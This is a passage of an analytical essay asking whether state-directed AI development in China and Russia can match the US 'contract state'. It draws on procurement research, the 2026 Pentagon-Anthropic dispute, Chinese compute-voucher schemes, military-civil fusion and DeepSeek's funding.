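# Can state-directed AI development in China and Russia match the US contract state?

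## The US contract state and what matching it would mean

The governments of the United States, China and Russia pursue advanced artificial intelligence in different ways. American companies build most of the world's most capable systems with private money. The federal government pays for some of the underlying research, buys finished products and negotiates terms with the companies. Most Chinese AI developers are also private companies, but the Chinese state sets goals for the industry and pushes firms towards them. Russia, which is under Western sanctions, relies on state-owned companies and its defence sector.

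The US is called a contract state because its government gets research and technology by contracting with private firms and universities instead of doing the work itself. China and Russia have versions of a state-directed model, in which the government sets an industry's goals and steers firms with money, ownership, procurement or orders. Americans asked in the 1950s whether state direction could keep up with contracting in Soviet rocketry, and the same question now applies to AI.

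An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which developers adjust by training it on large amounts of text, images and code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running such models takes computing power, or compute, which in practice means data centres full of specialised chips. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access. Export controls are government limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. In AI they apply mainly to chips and the machines that make them, and the US government uses them against both China and Russia.

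### Where the contract state came from

In 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, to turn civilian science to military use. The office signed contracts with universities and companies and left most researchers with their own employers instead of drafting them into government laboratories. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, ran the main American radar laboratory. On a principle of no loss and no gain, the government repaid contractors' direct costs plus an allowance for overheads, but paid no profit. Belenzon and Cioaca (2021), in *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, cite the economic historians Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat for the view that contracts suited the war because they gave officials flexibility when research was uncertain, while still letting them coordinate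 many teams and share information between them.

The armed services and the new civilian agencies kept the research contract after 1945, now usually paying a fee on top of costs. Don K. Price, a political scientist who had worked in the post-war defence bureaucracy, described the result in *Government and Science* (1954) as "federalism by contract". The federal government had long governed partly through the states, raising money and setting purposes while the states did the work. Price saw universities and corporations taking on the same role. He mostly approved, because the arrangement let the government use the country's best scientists without putting them under a central bureaucracy.

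H. L. Nieburg's *In the Name of Science* (1966) attacks what he called the contract state, arguing that public authority had passed into private hands. In his account, an agency that contracts out its research soon loses the engineers who could judge whether a contractor's work is good or its price fair, and then has to ask contractors what to buy next. Taxpayers carry the risk of failure, while a small group of favoured firms keeps the profit and the know-how.

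Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) argues that Americans' distrust of central power blocked repeated attempts to plan industry and to make weapons in state arsenals, so officials had to buy from private firms instead. Friedberg concludes that this restraint helped the United States sustain a long technological competition without stifling its civilian economy, whereas the Soviet command system could concentrate resources on a few military goals but eventually exhausted the country.

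The argument is persuasive as history, but it rests on one pair of countries, which differed in many ways besides procurement. The American economy was far larger, and its allies were rich. The Cold War shows that a country can contract out its military research and still win, but not that the contracts caused the victory. Unlike Soviet enterprises, China's AI companies today compete for customers and staff, and no ministry assigns them production quotas, so Friedberg's case against state command applies to them only in part.

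### How a contract divides the work

In a typical research contract, the agency names the problem and the contractor decides how to approach it. The division is seldom that clear, because a firm that knows the technology will try to shape the requirement before the agency writes it down. This was a large part of Nieburg's complaint.

Payment terms determine who bears the risk. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays allowable costs whether or not the research succeeds, while under a fixed-price contract the firm absorbs any overrun. Many firms accept thin margins on research because they expect a later production order that rivals will find hard to contest.

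Contractors have usually owned the results of their work. Bush's office used two patent clauses: one left title with the contractor and gave the government a free licence, and the other let the government decide who got title. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and small firms have generally kept patents from federally funded work, and a presidential memorandum of 1983 extended the practice to large companies. The government has an even weaker claim to technology that a firm has built at its own expense, such as frontier models, and must buy permission to use it on terms both sides accept.

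Federal contracts normally let the government terminate them for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the profits the firm expected from the rest. A contractor cannot stop in the middle of a job, but it can decline new terms or let the contract lapse. This freedom to refuse is the clearest difference between a contract and an order, though it has exceptions. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, a president can require firms to put national defence work first.

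### What guaranteed demand did for corporate research

If the hope of a later production order draws firms into research, its effect should be visible in data. Belenzon and Cioaca (2022) looked for this effect in *Buyers of First Resort*, an enlarged version of their earlier study, by matching $5.9 trillion of federal procurement contracts to 4,520 publicly traded American firms between 1980 and 2015. They measured research by the scientific papers of a firm's employees and development by patents. They treated a product contract awarded without open competition as the prize. Of the firms that won a research and development (R&D) contract, 78% later received at least one such product contract, compared with 32% of firms that never won an R&D contract.

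Simply comparing contractors with other firms would be misleading, because agencies do not award contracts at random. They may favour firms that are already doing well, or prop up firms in trouble. Belenzon and Cioaca therefore predicted each firm's contracts from changes in funding across its industry and at the agencies that buy from it. If Congress unexpectedly increases one agency's funding, firms already exposed to that agency will tend to win more contracts even if their own research has not improved, and the economists can then check whether those firms publish more. This works only if a firm's exposure was fixed beforehand and the funding change was unrelated to the firm's own performance. As a second test, they used the end of the Cold War, which moved federal money between industries for political reasons.

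On both tests, R&D contracts led firms to publish more science but had no detectable effect on patents. In the 2021 version, which covered contracts from only four departments, Belenzon and Cioaca estimated that each additional publication took about $5 million in R&D contracts. The 2022 results are strongest where a private market gives a firm the least reason to do research, namely for papers the firm's own patents never cite, papers that rivals' patents cite, and findings the firm has not patented. Larger firms responded more, probably because they could fulfil a big production order if they won one.

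The laser is their example of how this works. Military agencies funded competing teams to build one, and Hughes Research Laboratories, a military contractor, demonstrated the first in 1960. Civilian customers took years to arrive, and in 1969 the Defense Department still accounted for 63.4% of the laser market. Its purchases kept corporate laboratories improving the technology until the supermarket scanner and the optical disc appeared.

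The effect has since weakened, which Belenzon and Cioaca attribute to changes in how the government buys. Reforms in the 1980s and 1990s directed agencies to seek competition and to prefer commercially proven products. In their sample, R&D contracts fell from 29% of contract value in 1994 to 10% in 2015, while contracts under simplified commercial rules rose from zero to 14%. Competitive awards rose from 36% of all federal contract dollars in 1980 to 68% in 2015. Each change had a sensible purpose, such as lower prices or more transparency, but together they made winning a research race less likely to lead to a guaranteed sale, and more of the money went to firms that publish no science.

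The data end in 2015 and exclude privately held companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all privately held when they signed with the Pentagon. Corporate papers are also a poor measure of research in an industry that keeps its best methods secret. Still, the main finding suggests that contracting is most useful for technologies that no one else will yet pay for. Frontier AI in the 2020s has had plenty of customers and investors.

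### The Pentagon's contracts of July 2025

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The public announcements gave little detail. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act.

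The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". The Pentagon was paying them to adapt frontier models they already sold commercially, the kind of purchase that the 1990s reforms encouraged.

The rest of the bargain was an exchange of knowledge. The department could give the companies test data, briefings on military operations and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans, forecast the technology's direction and lead exercises on the dangers their own products might pose. The department cannot build or fully evaluate a frontier model itself, so it must take a good deal of advice from the companies that sell them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that letting companies report on their own risks was a conflict of interest. Nieburg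 made the same objection about missiles sixty years earlier.

These contracts provide very little of the companies' funding. OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round in February 2026, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon’s bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*. The ceiling of one Pentagon agreement is less than 0.2% of that sum, and the ceilings of all four add up to about 0.7%. The comparison is rough because actual payments may fall below the ceilings and the government also buys AI through other channels. But even federal purchases ten times as large would not pay for frontier AI development in the United States.

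Earlier contracts did more, because they helped to start the industries that American AI companies inherited. Belenzon and Cioaca cite the economist David Mowery, who made a case about semiconductors, computers and software similar to the one they make about the laser. Private investors and customers pay for what American AI companies build now.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the US government in 2026 showed that even small contracts can carry significant leverage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under a policy that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see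 what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping it.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on a new department-wide platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to help the department move to another supplier. Up to this point both parties were behaving much as the theory of the contract state predicts.

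On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, Hegseth would treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries. Alternatively, the department might treat the company as indispensable to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

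Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced a replacement deal within hours. Emil Michael, the official leading the Pentagon's negotiations, had called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, two days earlier, and Understanding AI reasonably treats a willing second supplier as the Pentagon's main source of bargaining power. OpenAI says its agreement also bars mass domestic surveillance and the direction of autonomous weapons. Understanding AI reads the published wording as restricting very little, because it mostly requires the department to follow existing law and its own policies.

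The punishment was severe because of the ban on contractors. Losing the agreement would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. By its own estimate, which it gave to the court, the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, assuming the ban stood in full. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company to ask what the designation meant for them. A government that provides only a small share of a firm's income can still do it great harm if the firm's other customers also sell to the government.

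Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. The Pentagon's memorandum had raised the possibility that Anthropic would disable Claude during a military operation, but by the time she ruled, the government no longer disputed that the company had no access to its models after delivering them. Lin also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the designation was signed, that "we are very close here". The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

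Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued the government's case on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical system leaves commanders unsure what they can rely on. This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, as Lin accepted, but a weaker one for forbidding other companies to deal with Anthropic.

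The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael insisting that the designation still stood. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Vincent (2026), in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, reported that 17 former officials from both parties backed the request, warning that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors". Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is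 Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

In September, meanwhile, the Pentagon was preparing to move its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. The switch missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, including Maven, the platform the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

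An American AI company can refuse its government, stay in business and win in at least one court, but refusing can cost it far more than the contract was worth. If the appeals ruling stands, the contract state will differ less from a state that gives orders than Price or Friedberg supposed.

### The Chinese and Russian arrangements

China's best-known models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which the state steers but does not own outright. A 2017 national plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, and ministries and local governments have since backed it with targets, investment funds and subsidies for computing. Under a policy of military-civil fusion, officials also try to move technology between civilian firms and the armed forces. Investors and the state share the risk, and the companies own their models, though they need official clearance before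 offering a chatbot to the public. China differs most from America in how far a company can refuse the government, since nobody would expect a Chinese court to rule that the defence minister had unlawfully punished a company for criticising the government.

The Russian state often owns the companies that it buys AI from. Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank, develops the GigaChat models. The main alternative comes from Yandex, a private internet company that its Dutch parent sold to Russian investors in 2024. State conglomerates such as Rostec do most of the defence work, and the war in Ukraine has given them urgent uses for AI in drones and targeting. Sanctions and export controls have barred Russian buyers from purchasing advanced chips openly since 2022. Russia also has far less private capital than China to fund what the state cannot, which makes it more like the Soviet case that Friedberg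 had in mind.

### Three meanings of "match"

To match the US contract state, China and Russia would have to match more than its system of contracts. They would also have to match the investors behind a $110 billion funding round, the customers who justify it and the chips the money buys. If either country falls short, the cause could be a lack of chips or capital, so the shortfall alone would not prove that state direction is a bad way to organise research. Likewise, a strong model from a private Chinese company may owe little to the state.

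"Match" can mean three things, and people who disagree about China sometimes mean different ones. In the most demanding sense, a Chinese or Russian model does as well as any American one across a broad range of tasks at a given moment. Tests can settle this, at least for models that outsiders can use. But if a company keeps its strongest system to itself, parity between released models overstates how close the two sides are.

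A country can also match the US by reaching each level of ability a fixed number of months after the American leader. That may be cheaper than leading, because a follower knows which approaches worked. How far behind the delay leaves the follower depends on the pace of progress. If ability on some measure doubles every year, a follower six months behind has about 71% of the leader's level. If it quadruples every year, the follower has 50%. The follower's disadvantage can therefore grow even while its lag in months stays the same. This matters most in contests such as cyberattack and defence, where a short lead may be decisive.

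The last meaning of matching is equal economic and military benefit. Factories, hospitals and armies gain from the AI they use, and a model well short of the frontier is good enough for many jobs. A country could therefore trail on every test and still gain as much as its rival by adopting AI faster, or it could have the best models and waste them. The Pentagon's conduct in 2026 shows that developing a model in a country doesn't guarantee that its government will use it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting, and within eight months the department had removed Claude from its systems.

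## The case that China's state direction can match it

People who think China can match the United States in AI argue that Beijing chooses the goals and then lets companies and local governments compete to meet them. They rarely claim that planners in Beijing know how to build a good model. On this account, the planners have to decide that China needs strong AI, but not which company will supply it.

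*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* (2026), an essay in the policy journal American Affairs, is the fullest statement of this view. It argues that China's mix of central goals and provincial rivalry has no American equivalent. Chinese officials describe their method in much the same way. The 2017 national AI plan lists market leadership among its basic principles, and Hangzhou's city government (2025) opened its draft AI plan with the phrase "market-led, government-guided". Slogans are weak evidence of what governments do, so the case depends on how the system works in practice.

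### Goals without assigned winners

China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation AI Development Plan in 2017. Its two stages towards the 2030 goal were for Chinese AI to keep pace with the world's best by 2020 and to achieve major breakthroughs by 2025. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan a year by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030. The plan did not divide these targets among companies. It worked mainly as a signal to ministries and cities, which wrote their own programmes to fit it, and to state banks and investors, which learned which projects their superiors would welcome.

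The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, gives AI far more space. American Affairs counts more than fifty mentions, nearly five times as many as in the 2021 plan. Some of the programmes beneath it have precise numbers. In January 2026, for example, the industry ministry and eight other agencies called for three to five general-purpose industrial models in use in manufacturing by 2027. American Affairs treats such figures as signs of priority rather than quotas, because local officials settle the details. (The wider AI Plus initiative of 2025 has adoption targets of its own.)

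The vagueness of the 2017 plan has advantages, because the plan came out five years before ChatGPT and would have aged badly if it had prescribed particular technologies. Analysts still disagree somewhat about what Beijing wants. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers care less about artificial general intelligence (AI that equals people at nearly all mental work) than about using AI throughout the economy. According to American Affairs, the central government has not yet chosen an approach and is backing several at once, from large language models to robots.

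### Public money that has to attract other money

The National AI Industry Investment Fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion, under the finance and industry ministries. Provinces that want a share usually have to commit their own money. This makes the central budget go further and puts pressure on provincial officials, who need a success to show for the local money they have spent.

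Much of the rest comes through guidance funds, in which a government puts in the first part of the capital, looks for matching money from banks, companies and private investors, and buys stakes in firms. The state may get its money back, which it can't with a grant, and it doesn't have to specify a product, as it would in an American procurement contract. Chan cites a new $138 billion national guidance fund for venture capital. The government hopes to raise that total over about twenty years, most of it from others. Hangzhou likewise wants its funds to steer more than 100 billion yuan into AI, including private capital.

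Officials can damage their careers by losing public money on a failed start-up, which makes them timid investors. Hangzhou's draft would therefore excuse fund managers for honest failures. If that protection works, it would remove a standard objection to government venture capital, though fund managers would also have less reason to be careful.

China's state AI investments are small by American standards. According to Chan, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, and the whole national AI fund is about 1.3% of that. Even Alibaba planned to invest only $53 billion over three years. Supporters of the Chinese model therefore have to show that state money goes further, by attracting other investors or by cutting costs for companies that would otherwise never start.

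### Compute vouchers

To cut those costs, local governments offer compute vouchers, which usually pay between 30% and 60% of a firm's bill for renting computing power. China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, encouraged the vouchers in December 2023, and cities across the country adopted them.

Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, set aside 1 billion yuan over four years and offered firms up to 60% of what they spend on computing power and models, according to Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025). American Affairs gives the total as 10 billion yuan, but the city's draft provides 250 million yuan a year, which over four years matches Xinhua's figure.

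Beijing is more selective. Under the city's 2026 voucher notice, research institutes working on priorities such as robotics or AI for science can recover up to half their bill, capped at 30 million yuan. Large industrial projects can recover up to 20%, capped at 5 million yuan, and open-source projects get the same rate with a cap of 1 million. Companies that have only registered a new model can recover up to 10%, capped at 300,000 yuan. Combined support from all levels of government can't exceed half the cost of a contract. The city also refuses to subsidise hardware that national authorities have called unsafe or advised against, so users of a foreign chip can lose the subsidy after a central government warning, even if the chip isn't banned.

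Districts inside Beijing add their own subsidies. Under its 2026 voucher guide, the Beijing Economic-Technological Development Area offers 30% of a firm's bill, up to 20 million yuan a year. Draft rules for Zhongguancun, the capital's main technology district, would provide up to 50% for Chinese-made computing power.

Rival cities have tried to outdo these terms. Shanghai's economy commission (2025) announced 600 million yuan of vouchers. The city pays up to 30% of the rent, and with district money a firm can get all of it back for up to a year, with preference for young and small firms. Wenzhou, a less prominent city in Hangzhou's province, caps support at 500,000 yuan per organisation. In its 2025 measures, Wenzhou's city government cites a provincial order and sets rates of 30% for Chinese computing power and 10% for the rest. Hangzhou's draft gives the same two rates for the national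 voucher. The central government's preference for Chinese chips has thus reached a provincial city unchanged, while the amount of support varies with local wealth.

### Eastern Data, Western Computing

China's AI companies are in coastal cities, far from the land and cheap electricity of the inland west. Since 2022 the National Development and Reform Commission has tried to connect the two regions through a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing", which has eight national computing hubs and ten data-centre clusters. A developer on the coast can train a model in Inner Mongolia or Guizhou because training does not need the instant responses that chatbot users expect.

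Local plans show how cities intend to take part. Hangzhou's draft calls for computing "enclaves" in the western hubs, with fast fibre links back to the city. Yinchuan's 2025 plan would make that northwestern city a "capital of computing power". Chongqing's municipal government (2026) wants 100 exaflops (100 billion billion calculations a second) available by 2027 and plans to draw part of its supply from Xinjiang, far to the northwest. Cities also run exchanges to make distant machines usable. For example, a 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau invites owners of computing power to report their capacity to a platform where local firms can rent it.

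This is the most centrally planned part of the system, and its record is mixed. Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption* reports that some western sites ran at 20 to 30% of capacity and that officials hoped vouchers would fill them. The vouchers are a second subsidy to make use of what the first one built, though a supporter can call this a system correcting itself.

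Scale is a bigger problem. According to an essay in American Affairs, Guizhou, one of the main hubs, should reach 190 exaflops in 2026 across more than fifty data centres. The essay estimates that this equals about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or a quarter of what xAI has at one site in Memphis. A national network can make fuller use of scarce chips, but it doesn't increase the supply.

### Why local officials join in

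The Communist Party appoints and promotes local leaders, who usually move on after a few years. According to American Affairs, they advance by delivering visible results in the sectors Beijing has named, so a mayor who wants a better job has good reason to attract AI companies.

Researchers disagree about how well this incentive works. In 2005, Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their provinces grew faster. In 2012, Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found no evidence that growth improved officials' rank within the party's Central Committee, where factional ties mattered more. Neither study concerns AI, and officials may pursue a national priority simply because ignoring it looks risky.

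Wang, Zhu and Lu (2026), in *警惕算力招商内卷*, an investigation for the state news agency's magazine *Outlook*, interviewed officials in the Yangtze delta who worried about missing an opportunity or falling behind neighbouring cities. One manufacturing city with little need for computing power introduced vouchers for it because the cities around it had, and then could not give some away.

In July 2025 Xi Jinping, China's leader, criticised provinces for all pursuing AI, computing power and electric vehicles, asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" Supporters of state direction can argue that this is how the system works, with the central government starting a race among provinces and later restraining it. It is harder for them to explain the observation in American Affairs that the provinces with useful special roles took them up because of their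 resources and existing industries, without instructions from Beijing. Guizhou's cheap hydropower, for example, might well have attracted data centres in an ordinary market too.

### What a start-up in Hangzhou saves

A twenty-person company in Hangzhou that trains models to spot flaws in cloth might spend 10 million yuan a year, about $1.5 million, on rented computing power. The subsidy it gets for this would depend first on whose chips it rents.

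The rates below come from Hangzhou's draft of April 2025, which kept the annual budget, the 30% and 20% city rates and the limit of 8 million yuan per firm from earlier city measures. The last row adds a draft offer from Shangcheng, a Hangzhou district, which would match the city's subsidy in full up to 5 million yuan a year. The right-hand column shows the result for a much larger developer with a bill of 100 million yuan.

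| Support | Rate | Subsidy on a 10m yuan bill | Subsidy on a 100m yuan bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| City voucher, foreign chips | 20% | 2m | 8m |
| City and national vouchers, foreign chips | 25% | 2.5m | 8m |
| City voucher, Chinese chips | 30% | 3m | 8m |
| City and national vouchers, Chinese chips | 45% | 4.5m | 8m |
| City voucher and district match, Chinese chips | 60% | 6m | 13m |

At best the start-up pays 4 million yuan instead of 10 million, a saving of 60%, which is also the maximum Xinhua reported for the city's final plan. Without the district's help, the city and national vouchers leave it paying 5.5 million for Chinese chips or 7.5 million for foreign ones. Foreign chips would have to do about 36% more work per yuan of rent, before vouchers, to be equally good value. The government has not ordered anyone to use Chinese chips, but its subsidies make foreign ones relatively expensive.

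The same company would get less money in Beijing. If it had just registered a new model, the city would give it 300,000 yuan. The development area's 30% would add 3 million, for a total of 3.3 million.

The limits matter more as firms grow. On Chinese chips, the combined city and national subsidy reaches 8 million yuan at a bill of about 17.8 million, and the company pays everything above that. A developer spending 100 million recovers 13% at most. Hangzhou can relax the limit for companies that build general-purpose models handling text, images and sound, and it offers up to 50 million yuan towards training a foundation model, one that other products can build on. But the model must first reach an internationally leading level in an outside evaluation, so the money doesn't fund attempts that fall short. The voucher budget is also small. At 8 million yuan each, 250 million yuan a year covers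 31 firms, in a city that had more than 500 AI companies in 2024.

The start-up could collect more than vouchers. The draft offers up to 500,000 yuan towards the cost of registering its model with the national internet regulator, up to 1 million if the city picks its software as a leading open-source project, and up to 5 million for a joint project with, say, a textile mill. A city fund might also buy shares in the company. But the city bases its voucher payments on actual spending, so the company still needs investors or a lender to cover its costs first.

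A company can also threaten to leave. Wang, Zhu and Lu describe a software company from Jiangsu province that set up a joint venture in Shanghai, where the city offered a subsidy and found it a partner with computing power. Another firm moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai, but its deputy general manager attributed the move to Shanghai's industry and the city's help in arranging trials with customers. The reporters heard similar views from many companies. Cheap computing power helps a small firm survive, but customers are harder for a city government to provide.

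### How the military reaches private firms

Military-civil fusion is supposed to let the armed forces benefit from the same competition. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015, and it is one of the main tasks in the 2017 AI plan. It was meant to open a defence market that state arms groups and their research institutes had long kept to themselves.

The People's Liberation Army now advertises many of its needs on a public procurement website. A private company can bid if it has the required security clearance and, for some equipment, a production licence. Other firms work as subcontractors to the state arms groups or through university laboratories. The Hangzhou start-up might sell its inspection software to an aircraft manufacturer without dealing with the army.

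Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University studied more than 2,800 AI-related military contract notices from 2023 and 2024 in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). State arms groups and research institutes still led, but most of the organisations that won repeatedly were companies that reported no state ownership, many of them founded since 2010. This is good evidence that such companies can win military contracts, but little evidence of the quality of their work, because contract notices don't record whether the products worked.

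Open-weight models provide a simpler route, because a military unit can download one from DeepSeek or Alibaba and run it on its own machines without asking the developer. The developer has no contract to refuse, so a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon could hardly arise. But this is a weak argument for state direction, because anyone, including the Pentagon, can download the same models.

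### The argument from numbers

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, makes an argument that depends less on subsidies. Gul counts three American companies as serious contenders at the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, and they have unlikely origins. Z.ai grew out of Tsinghua University. Xiaomi, which makes phones and household goods, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026 that reached OpenRouter's top three the same month. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun also have their own model families.

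Gul argues that China has "no single point of failure" because it has so many developers. If each developer independently had a 20% chance of producing an outstanding model in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 49% with three developers (1 − 0.8³) and about 89% with ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Open weights strengthen the effect, because if a company fails, its rivals can build on the models it has already published.

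This argument is weakest in assuming that the developers succeed or fail independently. Chinese developers face the same export controls and the same regulators, and many of them learn from the same American models. A shortage that stops one may stop all ten, and in the extreme case ten developers have no better chance than one. They also share a limited supply of chips, so if an outstanding model takes more computing power than any of them can gather, adding an eleventh developer makes matters worse. Chan finds that a lack of compute and capital holds Chinese developers back, which suggests that these objections matter.

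OpenRouter's figures also need some caution. They record which models developers choose to use, and a cheap model can be popular without being the most capable. The figures do show that China could lose any one of its AI companies and still compete, but they don't show whether those companies are bringing it closer to the American leaders.

It is unclear how much credit the state deserves for China's large number of AI developers. Provincial rivalry gives cities a reason to support a local developer even when the country already has ten others, whereas a single national programme would probably have merged them. But Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan paid for their models with money from their large private businesses, and would probably have done so without government vouchers.

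### DeepSeek's private beginnings

DeepSeek is the usual example. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, ran High-Flyer, a Hangzhou hedge fund that traded Chinese shares by algorithm. High-Flyer bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted their sale to China in October 2022, and in 2023 Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's research. Whatever local help it received, DeepSeek took no outside investment until June 2026, about a year and a half after its models made it famous.

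Beijing did not foresee DeepSeek. When the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek to build national AI platforms in 2017, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai did not yet exist. DeepSeek is therefore evidence against state direction if state direction means choosing winners.

Supporters of the Chinese model can answer that this is how the system ought to work. Beijing made AI a national priority, public universities trained the engineers, and the state let a hedge fund spend its profits on a research laboratory. When this outsider succeeded, public money was available to help it grow. The argument has some merit, and the universities are its strongest part, since Liang himself studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. But much the same could be said of Silicon Valley, with its public research grants and private investors, so the argument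 can't explain why one country would match the other.

The state has since moved closer to DeepSeek. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) reported that the June round raised more than 50 billion yuan and valued the company at over $50 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reported that Liang contributed enough of the money to keep control, and that the largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. In October DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion more. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* found some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that company records published in November listed two state-owned telephone companies, China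 Mobile and China Telecom, as investors.

The two rounds total roughly $23 billion in five months, about a fifth of the round OpenAI announced in February. China can now finance a leading developer on a scale that would have seemed unlikely in 2023. However, the state was one investor among many, and it invested only after the company had proved itself.

### Claims that evidence can test

If public support makes a difference, it should reach promising companies before they succeed, and those companies should then outperform similar ones that received none. DeepSeek's history suggests otherwise, but it is only one company, and a fair test needs many, including those that received support and failed.

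If having many AI developers helps China keep up, its best model should stay close to the American frontier even as the company behind it changes. If the leading Chinese company changes often but the gap with the US stays the same or grows, that would mean that having many developers helps China keep its position but not improve it.

Vouchers that favour Chinese chips will help only if developers can train strong models on those chips, and if the extra time and engineering don't cancel out what they save in rent. If provincial competition works, it will leave cities with different strengths and busy data centres. Xi's complaint will be the more accurate description of the system if competition mainly produces dozens of cities with the same plan and idle machines.

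## The case that authoritarian control prevents it

Economists who doubt that China or Russia can keep up usually accept that an authoritarian state can build a good AI model, but doubt that it can produce inventions and profitable products year after year. That takes many independent firms, and an unaccountable government gives firms little incentive to innovate.

Two recent essays apply this argument to AI. In *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, Guo and Xu (2026) emphasise that Chinese customers cannot buy enough. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, stresses that Russian entrepreneurs cannot be sure they will keep what they build.

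### Weak demand and soft budgets in China

Guo and Xu, economists at Stanford, start their argument with the Communist Party's control of courts, banks, universities and markets. The state holds resources that would otherwise raise household incomes or finance new businesses, and it invests in projects it chooses. Factories then make more than people can buy. Prices and profits fall, and firms have less reason to hire, which weakens demand further.

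Chinese AI developers suffer because their customers are struggling. High American wages give companies a strong reason to pay for software that saves labour, and those payments help fund the next model. A Chinese manufacturer with idle machines has less reason to pay. Falling prices also raise the real cost of borrowing. A firm that borrows at 3% while its selling prices fall 2% a year pays a real rate of about 5%. According to Guo and Xu, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025 and OpenAI had $12 billion in revenue. Baidu's, Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models each had between 10 and 150 million monthly users, mostly in China and often paying little or nothing.

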